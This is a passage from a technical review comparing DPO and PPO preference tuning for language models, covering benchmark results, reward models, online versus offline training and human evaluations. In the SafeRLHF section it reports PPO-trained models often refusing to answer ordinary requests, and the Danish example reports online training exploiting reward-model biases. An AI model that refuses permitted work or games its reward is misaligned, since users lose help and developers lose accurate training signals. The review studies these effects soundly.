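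GPT-4 also favored PPO, but this is weaker evidence. In a direct comparison, it preferred PPO's reply 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. Human judges split similarly, preferring PPO 45 to 29. Against iterative DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO by only 36 to 28.

The reward scores are more useful for ranking the models than for measuring the gaps between them. If they are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, PPO's lead of 0.186 over the SFT model means a judge should prefer PPO's replies about 55% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred them in 58 of the 71 comparisons where it chose a winner, or 82%.

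This order conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' result on the same dialogues, where DPO had a much higher win rate than PPO.

### How much did tuning PPO help?

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons often used PPO badly, and they recommend three changes to it. The changes made a large difference in programming but very little in dialogue. The table shows the results as each change is added. The programming column gives the share of introductory problems from the APPS benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts.

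| Version | Dialogue reward | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch, usually by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps updates about the same size whether the reward model's scores are spread widely or bunched together. In the earlier four-token example, the advantages were +0.5, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.22, so they become +1.34, +0.45, −1.34 and −0.45. The last token now loses probability because its advantage was below the batch average. A real batch contains thousands of tokens, so its average is much steadier.

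Larger batches reduce noise because each update averages over more replies. Increasing the batch from 64 replies to 512, the researchers' default, cuts the random error in the average by a factor of about 2.8.

A moving reference model is one that slowly follows the policy. After an update, PPO replaces the reference model's weights with a weighted average of their old values and the policy's current ones:

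$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the reference model moves slowly, so the KL penalty limits how quickly the policy changes and holds it less firmly to its starting point. The shared objective keeps the reference model frozen, so with this change the same $\beta$ no longer restricts PPO and DPO equally. But on dialogue, moving the reference model added only 0.002, so it can't explain PPO's lead.

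The three changes together account for only 0.012 of the 0.107 gap between PPO and DPO, and basic PPO scored 0.706 without them. PPO still depends on its settings, as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered its score by 0.089.

More recent work suggests that a better choice of reference can also improve on standard PPO in dialogue. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave PPO two KL penalties, one for drift from the original model $\pi_0$ and one for drift from the current policy $\pi_t$. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty for drift from a blend of the two, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, which improves as the policy does. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the method raised the average reward from 9.07 with standard PPO to 9.52, and the win rate over the starting model from 80.9% to 88.4%,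 as judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Helpfulness and safety

The SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues combined them into one preference, choosing the more helpful reply if both were safe and the safer reply otherwise. They scored the trained models for helpfulness with the dataset's official reward model and for harm with its official cost model, neither of which they used in training.

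In their main results for Llama-2-7B, PPO has a helpfulness score of +1.69 and DPO has −2.86, where zero is the level of Beaver, a model released with the dataset. But the two figures come from different training data. The DPO figures are identical to those of a run in which the researchers had removed many of the pairs, while the PPO figures match a run on all of them. Other tables in the paper allow closer comparisons:

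| Training data | Method | Helpfulness | Harm (lower is better) | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| | PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| All pairs, after SFT on the dataset's safe replies | DPO | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| | PPO | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe replies | DPO | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| | PPO | +5.88 | −9.12 | 92.6% |
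| Also without pairs of two safe replies | DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| | PPO | −8.04 | −4.51 | 94.9% |

PPO leads by a wide margin on every measure in the top three settings, but DPO leads on every measure in the last one. Removing the pairs with two safe replies took away the examples that taught helpfulness, and Xu and colleagues found that PPO then often refused to answer, since its reward model had learned only about safety. DPO also lost helpfulness, but less than PPO did. DPO had another advantage in the two filtered settings because its runs started from the model with the extra SFT, while PPO's apparently didn't.

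That extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe replies raised DPO's share of safe replies by 16.4 percentage points. The original model had been trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and its replies differed from those in SafeRLHF. PPO's share was already 99.5%, so it had almost no room to improve on safety, but its helpfulness rose by about as much as DPO's.

Iterative DPO caught up with PPO only on safety. Over four rounds, its share of safe replies rose from 86.7% to 99.9%, while its helpfulness score stayed near −3.

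### Five datasets, eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues tested whether PPO's advantage extends to a model's abilities. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already undergone SFT, and tuned it with both methods on each of five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs DPO used and took prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each to limit costs and keep sizes equal.

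The comparison covers performance on eleven benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. It does not cover the two methods' learned rewards. The table shows the overall averages, then PPO's lead over DPO in the three categories closest to chat.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety |
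|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.1 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | −1.0 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.6 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO has a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its lead in mathematics reaches 2.5 points. The figures have no error bars, so the leads of 0.1 and 0.3 may be due to chance, though PPO's lead on all five datasets is some evidence of a real difference.

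Most of PPO's advantage lies outside conversation. Averaged over the datasets, PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but only 0.1 in instruction following, and it trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 in safety, but that lead comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, safety was almost the same with either method. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

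PPO's 0.1-point lead in instruction following combines a lead on AlpacaEval with a deficit on IFEval. The category includes two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges replies to general requests, and IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit constraints such as a minimum length. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the original version. For its overall lead to be only 0.1 points, it must have trailed by about 3 points or more on IFEval. So GPT-4 rated PPO's replies higher even though they broke explicit instructions more often. AlpacaEval is the closest of these benchmarks to a measure of reward fit, at least for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels.

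Changing the dataset had a larger effect than changing the method. Moving from Anthropic's dialogues to UltraFeedback added 3.2 points to DPO's average and 4.3 to PPO's, while moving from DPO to PPO added at most 1.2. In a wider test of DPO on 14 datasets, averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

In this study, UltraFeedback was the best dataset for both methods, and PPO's lead there was as large as on any other. The two methods came closest on Anthropic's dialogues, which gave worse results with either method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, but these results don't support that.

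Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would help PPO. They replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The larger model was clearly better at picking the best of 16 replies from the SFT model, raising the average on the benchmarks used for that test from 56.9 to 61.1. But after PPO training, the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly from gains in mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.1 to 26.7. A more accurate reward model therefore doesn't guarantee noticeably better chat.

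These gains required much more training time. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, after about ten hours of training for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating replies took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues tried generating 512 replies at once instead of 64, which was five times faster but lowered the average by 0.6 points. Xu and colleagues recommend large batches, but they tested something different. Ivison and colleagues still updated the model on 64 replies at a time, so generating more at once did not reduce the noise in each update, and by the later updates the model had changed since it wrote the replies.

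### Where PPO gave no advantage

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on an 11-billion-parameter Polish language model. They report in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* that PPO, with a reward model they had built for Polish, gave no improvement over DPO. They give no scores or settings for the PPO run, so the result shows only that one capable team found PPO not worth using.

Their data were unusually well suited to DPO. They scored both replies in each pair from 0 to 10 with large language models and discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. This helps because DPO ignores how much better one reply is than the other. If the rejected reply had the higher score, they swapped the labels. People then reviewed the whole dataset, which ended up with about 72,000 examples. Their aim also favoured a simple method, since they mainly wanted a consistent style of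 formatting and dialogue.

The report's final model used DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty whenever the chosen reply becomes less probable than under the reference model. This penalty directly counters likelihood displacement. The final model is therefore evidence for a modified DPO rather than the standard version.

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, found that DPO improved a dialogue model while PPO made it slightly worse. The model was tiny (135 million parameters) and was trained only on transcripts of young children talking with their caregivers. For DPO, the chosen reply in each pair was what the child actually said, and the rejected one was a random child's utterance with the same number of words. The test measured how often the model gave the real reply a higher probability in 8,000 held-out pairs of the same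 kind.

PPO had no access to the children's real replies. Three of its four rewards relied instead on a "teacher", a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote a child-like answer to each caregiver's remark. These rewards measured the small model's word overlap with the teacher's answer, its similarity in meaning to that answer, and the probability the teacher assigned to the small model's reply compared with ten of the teacher's own. For the fourth, another language model, OLMo, rated each reply from 0 to 5.

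| Training | Accuracy on dialogue pairs |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.3% |
| DPO, real replies chosen | 68.4% |
| DPO, teacher's replies chosen | 64.9% |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0% |
| PPO, similarity in meaning | 61.1% |
| PPO, OLMo's rating | 60.6% |
| PPO, teacher's probability | 63.7% |

DPO's gain of 4.1 points is too large to be chance with 8,000 pairs. But the test has the model rank a real reply above a random one, which is what DPO trained it to do. PPO trained the model to write replies, which the test doesn't measure.

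DPO with the teacher's replies is a fairer comparison, because it used much the same information as PPO. It gained only 0.6 points, so most of DPO's advantage came from training on real children's replies. It still did better than all four PPO runs, but only by 1.2 points in the closest case.

PPO raised some of its rewards. With the reward based on the teacher's probability, the model's replies at first beat about six of the teacher's ten answers, then about eight, then slightly fewer. This gain didn't improve its test results. With OLMo's rating, the reward rose by about half a point and then declined, so Padovani and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint. They hadn't searched extensively for good settings for either method, and they didn't score DPO's replies with PPO's rewards, so their study can't show which method would have earned the higher reward.

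### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons mostly replace PPO with GRPO or another method that trains on a reward, but they still provide evidence about whether training on a reward has an advantage over DPO.

PPO and related methods lead DPO most clearly on tasks with checkable answers. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that PPO solved 22.4% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContest, while iterative DPO solved 3.2% and standard DPO solved none. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems using the same software for every method. With 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO solved 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. With 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, 34.0% to 32.5%. On three tests of general reasoning and common sense, all the methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored within half a point of one another.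 A method's lead on the task it trained for may therefore be a poor guide to its effect elsewhere, including in conversation.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) returns to Anthropic's dialogues. It compares DPO with an objective called "direct reward", which belongs on PPO's side of the comparison but need not be PPO itself. Each tuned model competed against the original instruction-tuned Qwen or Gemma model in 800 comparisons, and the win rates exclude ties:

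| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

Without the extra SFT, DPO did not improve either model, while direct reward improved both considerably. This can happen even if the DPO loss falls throughout the run. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

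After SFT, which method does better depends on the model. Direct reward is far ahead on Gemma, but DPO leads by 8.2 points on Qwen, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Most of DPO's win rate on Qwen comes from SFT, which had already brought it to 79.0%. DPO raised that by about three points, while direct reward lowered it by about five.

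## Why do the comparisons disagree?

In 2024, two research teams tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's dialogues and ranked DPO and PPO in opposite orders. Both teams had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' replies with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. In Xu and colleagues' study, PPO won 57 of 100 comparisons and DPO won 55, and each tied 21. In Ahmadian and colleagues' study, PPO won 32.0% and DPO won 61.9%. DPO did well in both studies, so the disagreement is mostly about PPO's results.

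### A PPO run that went badly

Neither a poor reward model nor learning from fresh replies in general can explain PPO's low win rate in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. RLOO, their multi-sample version of REINFORCE, also learned from fresh replies scored by the same reward model, and its win rate was 64.1%.

PPO also did poorly at maximizing reward, which is what it is designed to do. On test prompts it consistently earned a lower reward than vanilla policy gradient (PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping), which in turn earned less than RLOO. The win rates followed the same order. Clipping made little difference, so the most likely cause of PPO's lower reward is $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO relies on its critic's predictions.

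Xu and colleagues recommend three changes to PPO, but these can't explain the disagreement, because their basic version of PPO did almost as well on dialogue. They also started from Llama 2, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues used the original Llama. Llama 2 may have helped PPO, although PPO also trailed DPO on the same dialogues when Ahmadian and colleagues started from Pythia.

The two studies don't conflict on learned reward. Ahmadian and colleagues measured it only for the methods that train on newly generated replies, so they have no figure for DPO.

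### Replies that the dataset doesn't contain

In both studies, DPO trained on the dataset's fixed pairs, while PPO trained on replies the model had just generated. Because both studies share this difference, it can't explain why they disagree, but it may explain why PPO tends to outperform DPO when PPO works properly.

Kim and colleagues derive what one small DPO step does to a reply's implicit reward. Let $P$ be the share of its comparisons that the reply really wins, and $P_\theta$ the share implied by the policy's current implicit rewards. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the change is approximately

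$$\Delta \hat r_\theta(x,y)\approx 2\eta\;p(x,y)\,\big(P-P_\theta\big)\left(\frac{\partial \hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the reply appears in the data. Suppose the warm reply to the panicking user wins 73% of its comparisons. The untrained policy implies 50%, so the gap is 0.23 and the implicit reward rises. The rise stops once the policy also implies 73%.

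DPO does not penalize a reply that appears in no preference pair, however bad the reply is, because $p(x,y)$ is zero and so is the update.

The DPO formula leaves out the influence of one reply on another, but a real model uses the same weights for all replies, so training on some can change the probability of others. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, a reply similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable, while the probability of unrelated replies hardly changed. DPO can thus affect replies outside the dataset, but the data provides no way to check whether the effect is good.

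#### Testing fresh replies with the same loss

It isn't obvious that fresh replies should help, because the reward model that scores them was usually trained on the same pairs as DPO and so adds no new information about what people like. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used IPO, the DPO variant that aims for a fixed gap between replies, and changed only where the replies came from. The offline version used a fixed dataset. The online version sampled replies from the current policy and used a preference model to pick the better one.

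The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human judgement, first to relabel four public datasets, including Anthropic's dialogues and conversations from Chatbot Arena, and later to evaluate the results. The policies and the preference models used in training had 770 million parameters. Since both versions could score better by moving further from the SFT model, the researchers compared them at equal KL divergence.

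Online training performed better than offline training at most levels of KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the setup favored offline training. The researchers pooled the offline results over many combinations of settings but ran online training with just one.

They then tested several explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
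| Online training sees more varied replies | Save all the online replies, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The dataset's replies are too poor | Train offline on replies from the finished online model | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Losses that contrast two replies cause the problem | Imitate the better reply and ignore the other | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
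| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The most revealing test shuffled the replies saved from an online run and trained a policy on them offline. Without the shuffling, this training would have repeated the online run step for step. The policy usually did much worse after thorough shuffling, even though it saw exactly the same replies and labels. So it matters that the policy trains on each reply while it is still likely to write it. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the replies can be slightly out of date.

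The second test shows that good replies aren't enough if they come from a model too unlike the policy. Offline training did better when at least one reply in each pair came from the SFT model. Widening the contrast between the two replies did not help by itself. This counts against the theory behind the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 datasets, in which a strong model wrote one reply and a weak model wrote the other. However, Tang and colleagues' policies were far smaller and trained with a different loss.

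#### How often do the replies need refreshing?

Tang and colleagues didn't run PPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* comes closer to a direct comparison. It tests DPO on three schedules against GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no critic. Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 1,000 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. Every method used the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. GRPO trained on the reward model's scores directly, while DPO trained on pairs made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several replies.

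In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the offline version of DPO always used replies from the starting model. The semi-online versions switched to the current model's replies every 5 or 10 training steps, and the online version did so at every step. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of harder requests:

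| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

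Moving from offline to online DPO raised scores by 12 to 30 points, while moving from online DPO to GRPO changed them by −8 to +4 points. The source of the replies therefore mattered much more than the choice of method. Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns. Refreshing every 10 steps was nearly as good as refreshing at every step, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

The pattern was similar for mathematics problems with checkable answers. On one benchmark, offline DPO solved 53.7% of the problems, compared with 58.1% for GRPO and between 57.2% and 58.9% for the online and semi-online versions of DPO.

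Fresh replies may also reduce likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen replies. In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO didn't lower that probability much, and adding an SFT term to the loss, a common remedy, didn't help. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the winning replies in their original datasets fell in every experiment, but most sharply with offline training.

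If the source of the replies is what matters, PPO should also lose its advantage when it learns from a fixed dataset. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work by Ethayarajh and colleagues in which PPO trained on static data performed about as well as offline DPO.

#### An exception in Danish

Fresh replies don't always help. In *CroCo* (2026), which covers preference tuning across languages, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's average on a set of Danish tasks by about 0.6 within 200 steps and held the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model and was much less steady. According to the paper, online training optimises against the reward model's live scores and so learns to exploit its biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label pairs.

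The paper says this happens when the reward model is external to the policy. That can't be the whole reason, because the Llama experiments also used an external reward model, and online training won easily there. A more specific explanation would be that the reward model judges Danish poorly, which would fit the idea that fresh replies are only as useful as the scores they receive.

Yoshida and colleagues' experiment is another exception to the general pattern. Their offline DPO raised the reward far more than PPO did, but it also made many more passes through the data.

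### The starting checkpoint

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026), doing SFT first seems to reverse which of the two methods does better on Qwen. On Gemma, reinforcement learning did better with or without SFT.

The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which used different information from DPO. In each DPO pair, the chosen reply was one of 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children, and the rejected reply came from Qwen. The rejected replies came from Qwen even when the model being trained was Gemma, so Gemma learned to avoid another model's replies. GRPO with the "direct reward" did not use the demonstrations. Its reward was the average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

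The paper's main subject is a third approach. A small classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own replies using eight features, including the two scores, the topic and the length. The more a reply resembles a demonstration, the higher its reward, and GRPO trains on that. The table gives each model's win rate against its original instruct version, leaving out ties:

| Starting model | Before tuning | DPO | GRPO, direct reward | GRPO, reward from demonstrations |
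|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruct | 50% by definition | 46.9% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, after SFT | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma, instruct | 50% by definition | 47.1% | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemma, after SFT | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% | 61.8% |

In every row, DPO's win rate is close to the starting model's, which falls within DPO's 95% confidence interval. DPO may have changed the models very little. It ran for 250 steps with $\beta$ at 0.5, five times the default in the original DPO paper. GRPO ran for 1,250 steps with $\beta$ at 0.01. The two $\beta$ values aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but the difference in steps is large.

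On Qwen, GRPO with the direct reward reached about the same level from both starting points, so preserving the gain from SFT was enough for DPO to finish ahead. On Gemma, SFT had produced no gain, so DPO could not get ahead this way.

The direct reward may have undone some of what Qwen learned from SFT. The demonstrations and the instructions for the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed by audience, but the reward's two scores came from the same fixed prompts for adults and children. After GRPO, Qwen's win rate fell from 71.9% to 68.6% for adults and from 85.8% to 79.0% for children. We would expect a larger drop for children if the model had lost some of its adaptation to them, though the paper doesn't test this.

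The last column is a fairer comparison with DPO, since both methods used the demonstrations. GRPO has the higher win rate in all four rows, so the reversal disappears. But its lead is clear only in the first row, because the confidence intervals overlap in the other three. GRPO also used the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as features, while DPO didn't. Each model was compared only with its original version, so these figures don't show how often GRPO's replies would beat DPO's.

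Xu and colleagues give more direct evidence that DPO's results depend on the model it starts from. On the SafeRLHF dataset, DPO produced a much safer model when they first ran SFT on the dataset's safe replies. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about replies close to the SFT model, because SFT on a dataset brings the policy closer to the replies that DPO then trains on. Ahmadian and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred replies in Anthropic's dialogues before DPO, which probably helped DPO in their comparison.

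### When a model can't represent the right answer

Even with ideal data and training, the two methods can differ if one of the models is too limited. Shi and colleagues work out who wins in each case. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and they measure success by the shared objective with people's true rewards:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
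|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Reward model plus reinforcement learning at least as good | Either may win |

In the top-right case, the reward model can't represent people's preferences, and its errors carry over to PPO. DPO has no separate reward model to introduce such errors. In the bottom-left case, PPO uses the true reward to search for the best policy within its limits, while DPO searches for the policy that best predicts the labels, which may be a different one.

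Fresh replies don't necessarily help in the bottom-left case. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to make it follow the true objective. In the bottom-right case, PPO and offline DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limits, and online DPO can then beat both.

Shi and colleagues think that, for real dialogue models, the policy usually has a harder task than the reward model. The reward model only has to score a finished reply, while the policy chooses one token at a time and so has to predict, after each token, how good the reply is likely to become.

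Suppose that a reply can begin with "That" or "Just". After "That", it ends either as a sympathetic sentence with a reward of 2 or as a dismissive one with a reward of 0. After "Just", the reward is always 1. With $\beta=1$, the value of a first token is

$$q(\text{token})=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{endings}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r}\big]$$

If the reference model writes the sympathetic ending half the time, "That" has a value of $\log(0.5e^2+0.5)$, or 1.43, which is higher than the value of 1 for "Just". If it writes that ending a tenth of the time, the value of "That" falls to 0.49, and "Just" is better. The three rewards are the same in both cases, so the reward model has nothing new to learn, but the policy has to learn a different preference for the first word because the better choice also depends on the reference model.

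Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and online DPO won when only the reward model was limited. Online DPO also won when both were limited, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two. Because the researchers created these limits themselves, the results show that the effects can occur in a language model, but not how common they are.

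They also use the theory to interpret earlier comparisons. In the original DPO paper, DPO beat a PPO model whose reward model started from GPT-2 Large, which they consider weak. They see Xu and colleagues' and Ivison and colleagues' results as cases of PPO winning with a good reward signal. This interpretation is plausible, but Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model improved PPO's overall average by only 0.6 points. It also doesn't account for Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO results, since RLOO succeeded with the same reward model.

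The theory can't explain Yoshida and colleagues' result either. They evaluated both methods with the reward model used to train them, so its scores were the true reward for that comparison. PPO should then have done at least as well as DPO, but it didn't, which suggests that PPO fell well short of the perfect optimisation the theory assumes.

#### How much data each method needs

In Shi and colleagues' example with limited data, each reply has two tokens and a model describes it by $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error can be as low as roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is about $d/n$.

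The comparisons disagree because DPO depends on the reference model. If people care only about warmth and accuracy, a reward model can ignore every other feature. But DPO has to learn the value of each first token, which also depends on how the reference model tends to continue, and that may involve all the features.

The size of the saving depends on $k$. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 1,000 features are relevant, $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as much data as DPO, ignoring constants. If only ten features are relevant, it would need about a fourteenth.

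The saving in the $k\log d/n$ result requires fitting the reward model with a method that allows only a few features to count, and finding the best few is generally impractical. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is slower than DPO's rate. Developers don't usually impose either restriction on a reward model, so although the theorem shows that DPO can waste data, it doesn't establish how much an ordinary reward model saves.

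### How well does a DPO model rank replies?

A DPO-trained model is in a sense also a reward model, because its implicit reward gives every reply a score. The evidence suggests that these scores are usually less accurate than a separate reward model's, particularly on replies unlike the training data, so a developer may lose something by skipping the reward model.

Tang and colleagues compared separate preference models with offline-trained policies of the same size, measuring how often each picked the reply that the golden preference model rated better. The preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, depending on the dataset, while the policies peaked at about 70%. The researchers also tested both on pairs of replies that the online policy wrote during training, which grew steadily less like the original dataset. The preference models' accuracy fell over time but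 generally stayed well above the policies'.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because the preference models took both replies as input together, whereas an implicit reward scores each reply alone. Tang and colleagues suggest that a standard reward model, which also scores one reply at a time, would have been a better comparison. The policies were also trained with the IPO loss.

Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with DPO and once as an ordinary reward model. The ordinary reward model was more accurate when data were scarce, both for overall quality and for safety. They also cite a larger study by Razin and colleagues, with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO again learned the reward less well.

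#### Good rankers and good writers

A policy that ranks preference pairs more accurately doesn't necessarily write better replies. Across Tang and colleagues' offline runs, a policy's accuracy on the preference dataset had little relation to the win rate of its replies. The online policies wrote better replies than the offline ones but ranked the dataset's pairs correctly less than half the time.

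Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way the training data keeps changing in online training. As soon as the policy learns to separate one batch of replies, it starts generating different ones, so it never trains on a fixed set for long. In offline training, the policy keeps getting better at separating the same pairs, often by lowering the probability of both replies and lowering the losing one's much more. The model then becomes less likely to generate even the winning reply.

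Which method wins can depend on what a comparison measures. Tests in which a model ranks fixed pairs of replies, like the one Padovani and colleagues used, favour DPO, while tests that score new replies favour methods in which the model generates replies during training.

Separate reward models have a related weakness. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the classifier scored a GPT-5.1 demonstration higher than another model's reply 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 replies by that other model, its choice beat a random alternative only 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. Telling two models' replies apart is much easier than choosing among replies from one model, which is closer to what a reward model has to do in PPO.

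Tang and colleagues' policies also did poorly on that second task, and none of them, online or offline, could rank its own replies significantly better than chance. A policy at the exact optimum of the shared objective would rank its own replies correctly, so these policies were probably all far from that optimum, where the two methods are equivalent in theory.

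## Which method's replies do people prefer?

People have compared DPO and PPO outputs directly in only a few published experiments, and neither method has won by much. In the best-known experiment, raters preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts. Listeners who compared replies for a voice assistant found little difference between the two methods. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on Anthropic's dialogues, both GPT-4 and human judges tended to prefer PPO. Most other comparisons use a language model as the judge, and language models are less reliable at judging naturalness than at judging questions with concrete answers.

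### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed raters Reddit posts, each with one summary from a DPO model and one from a PPO model, and asked which summary better covered the most important points. Both models had started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. The raters chose the DPO summary 58% of the time.

The two models used different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0 a model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. PPO used 0, its best setting, and DPO used 0.25. This is reasonable for comparing each method at its best, but temperature can matter more than the method. When the raters compared PPO's summaries at temperature 1 with its summaries at 0, they chose the ones at temperature 1 only 17% of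 the time.

The table shows how often each judge preferred summaries from the method on the left to those from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged with two prompts, a simple one and one that added conciseness as a criterion.

| Summaries | Human judgments | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% | 65% |
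| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% | – |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 87% |

The raters were volunteers from among Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, and most had a background in computer science. Most of the 150 DPO–PPO pairs had two raters, who agreed 65% of the time. If each had independently had a 58% chance of picking DPO, they would have agreed 51% of the time, so they must often have found the summaries hard to tell apart. A second verdict on the same pair adds less information than a verdict on a new one, so the preference for DPO is probably real but could be slight, with a true rate probably between 51% and 65%.

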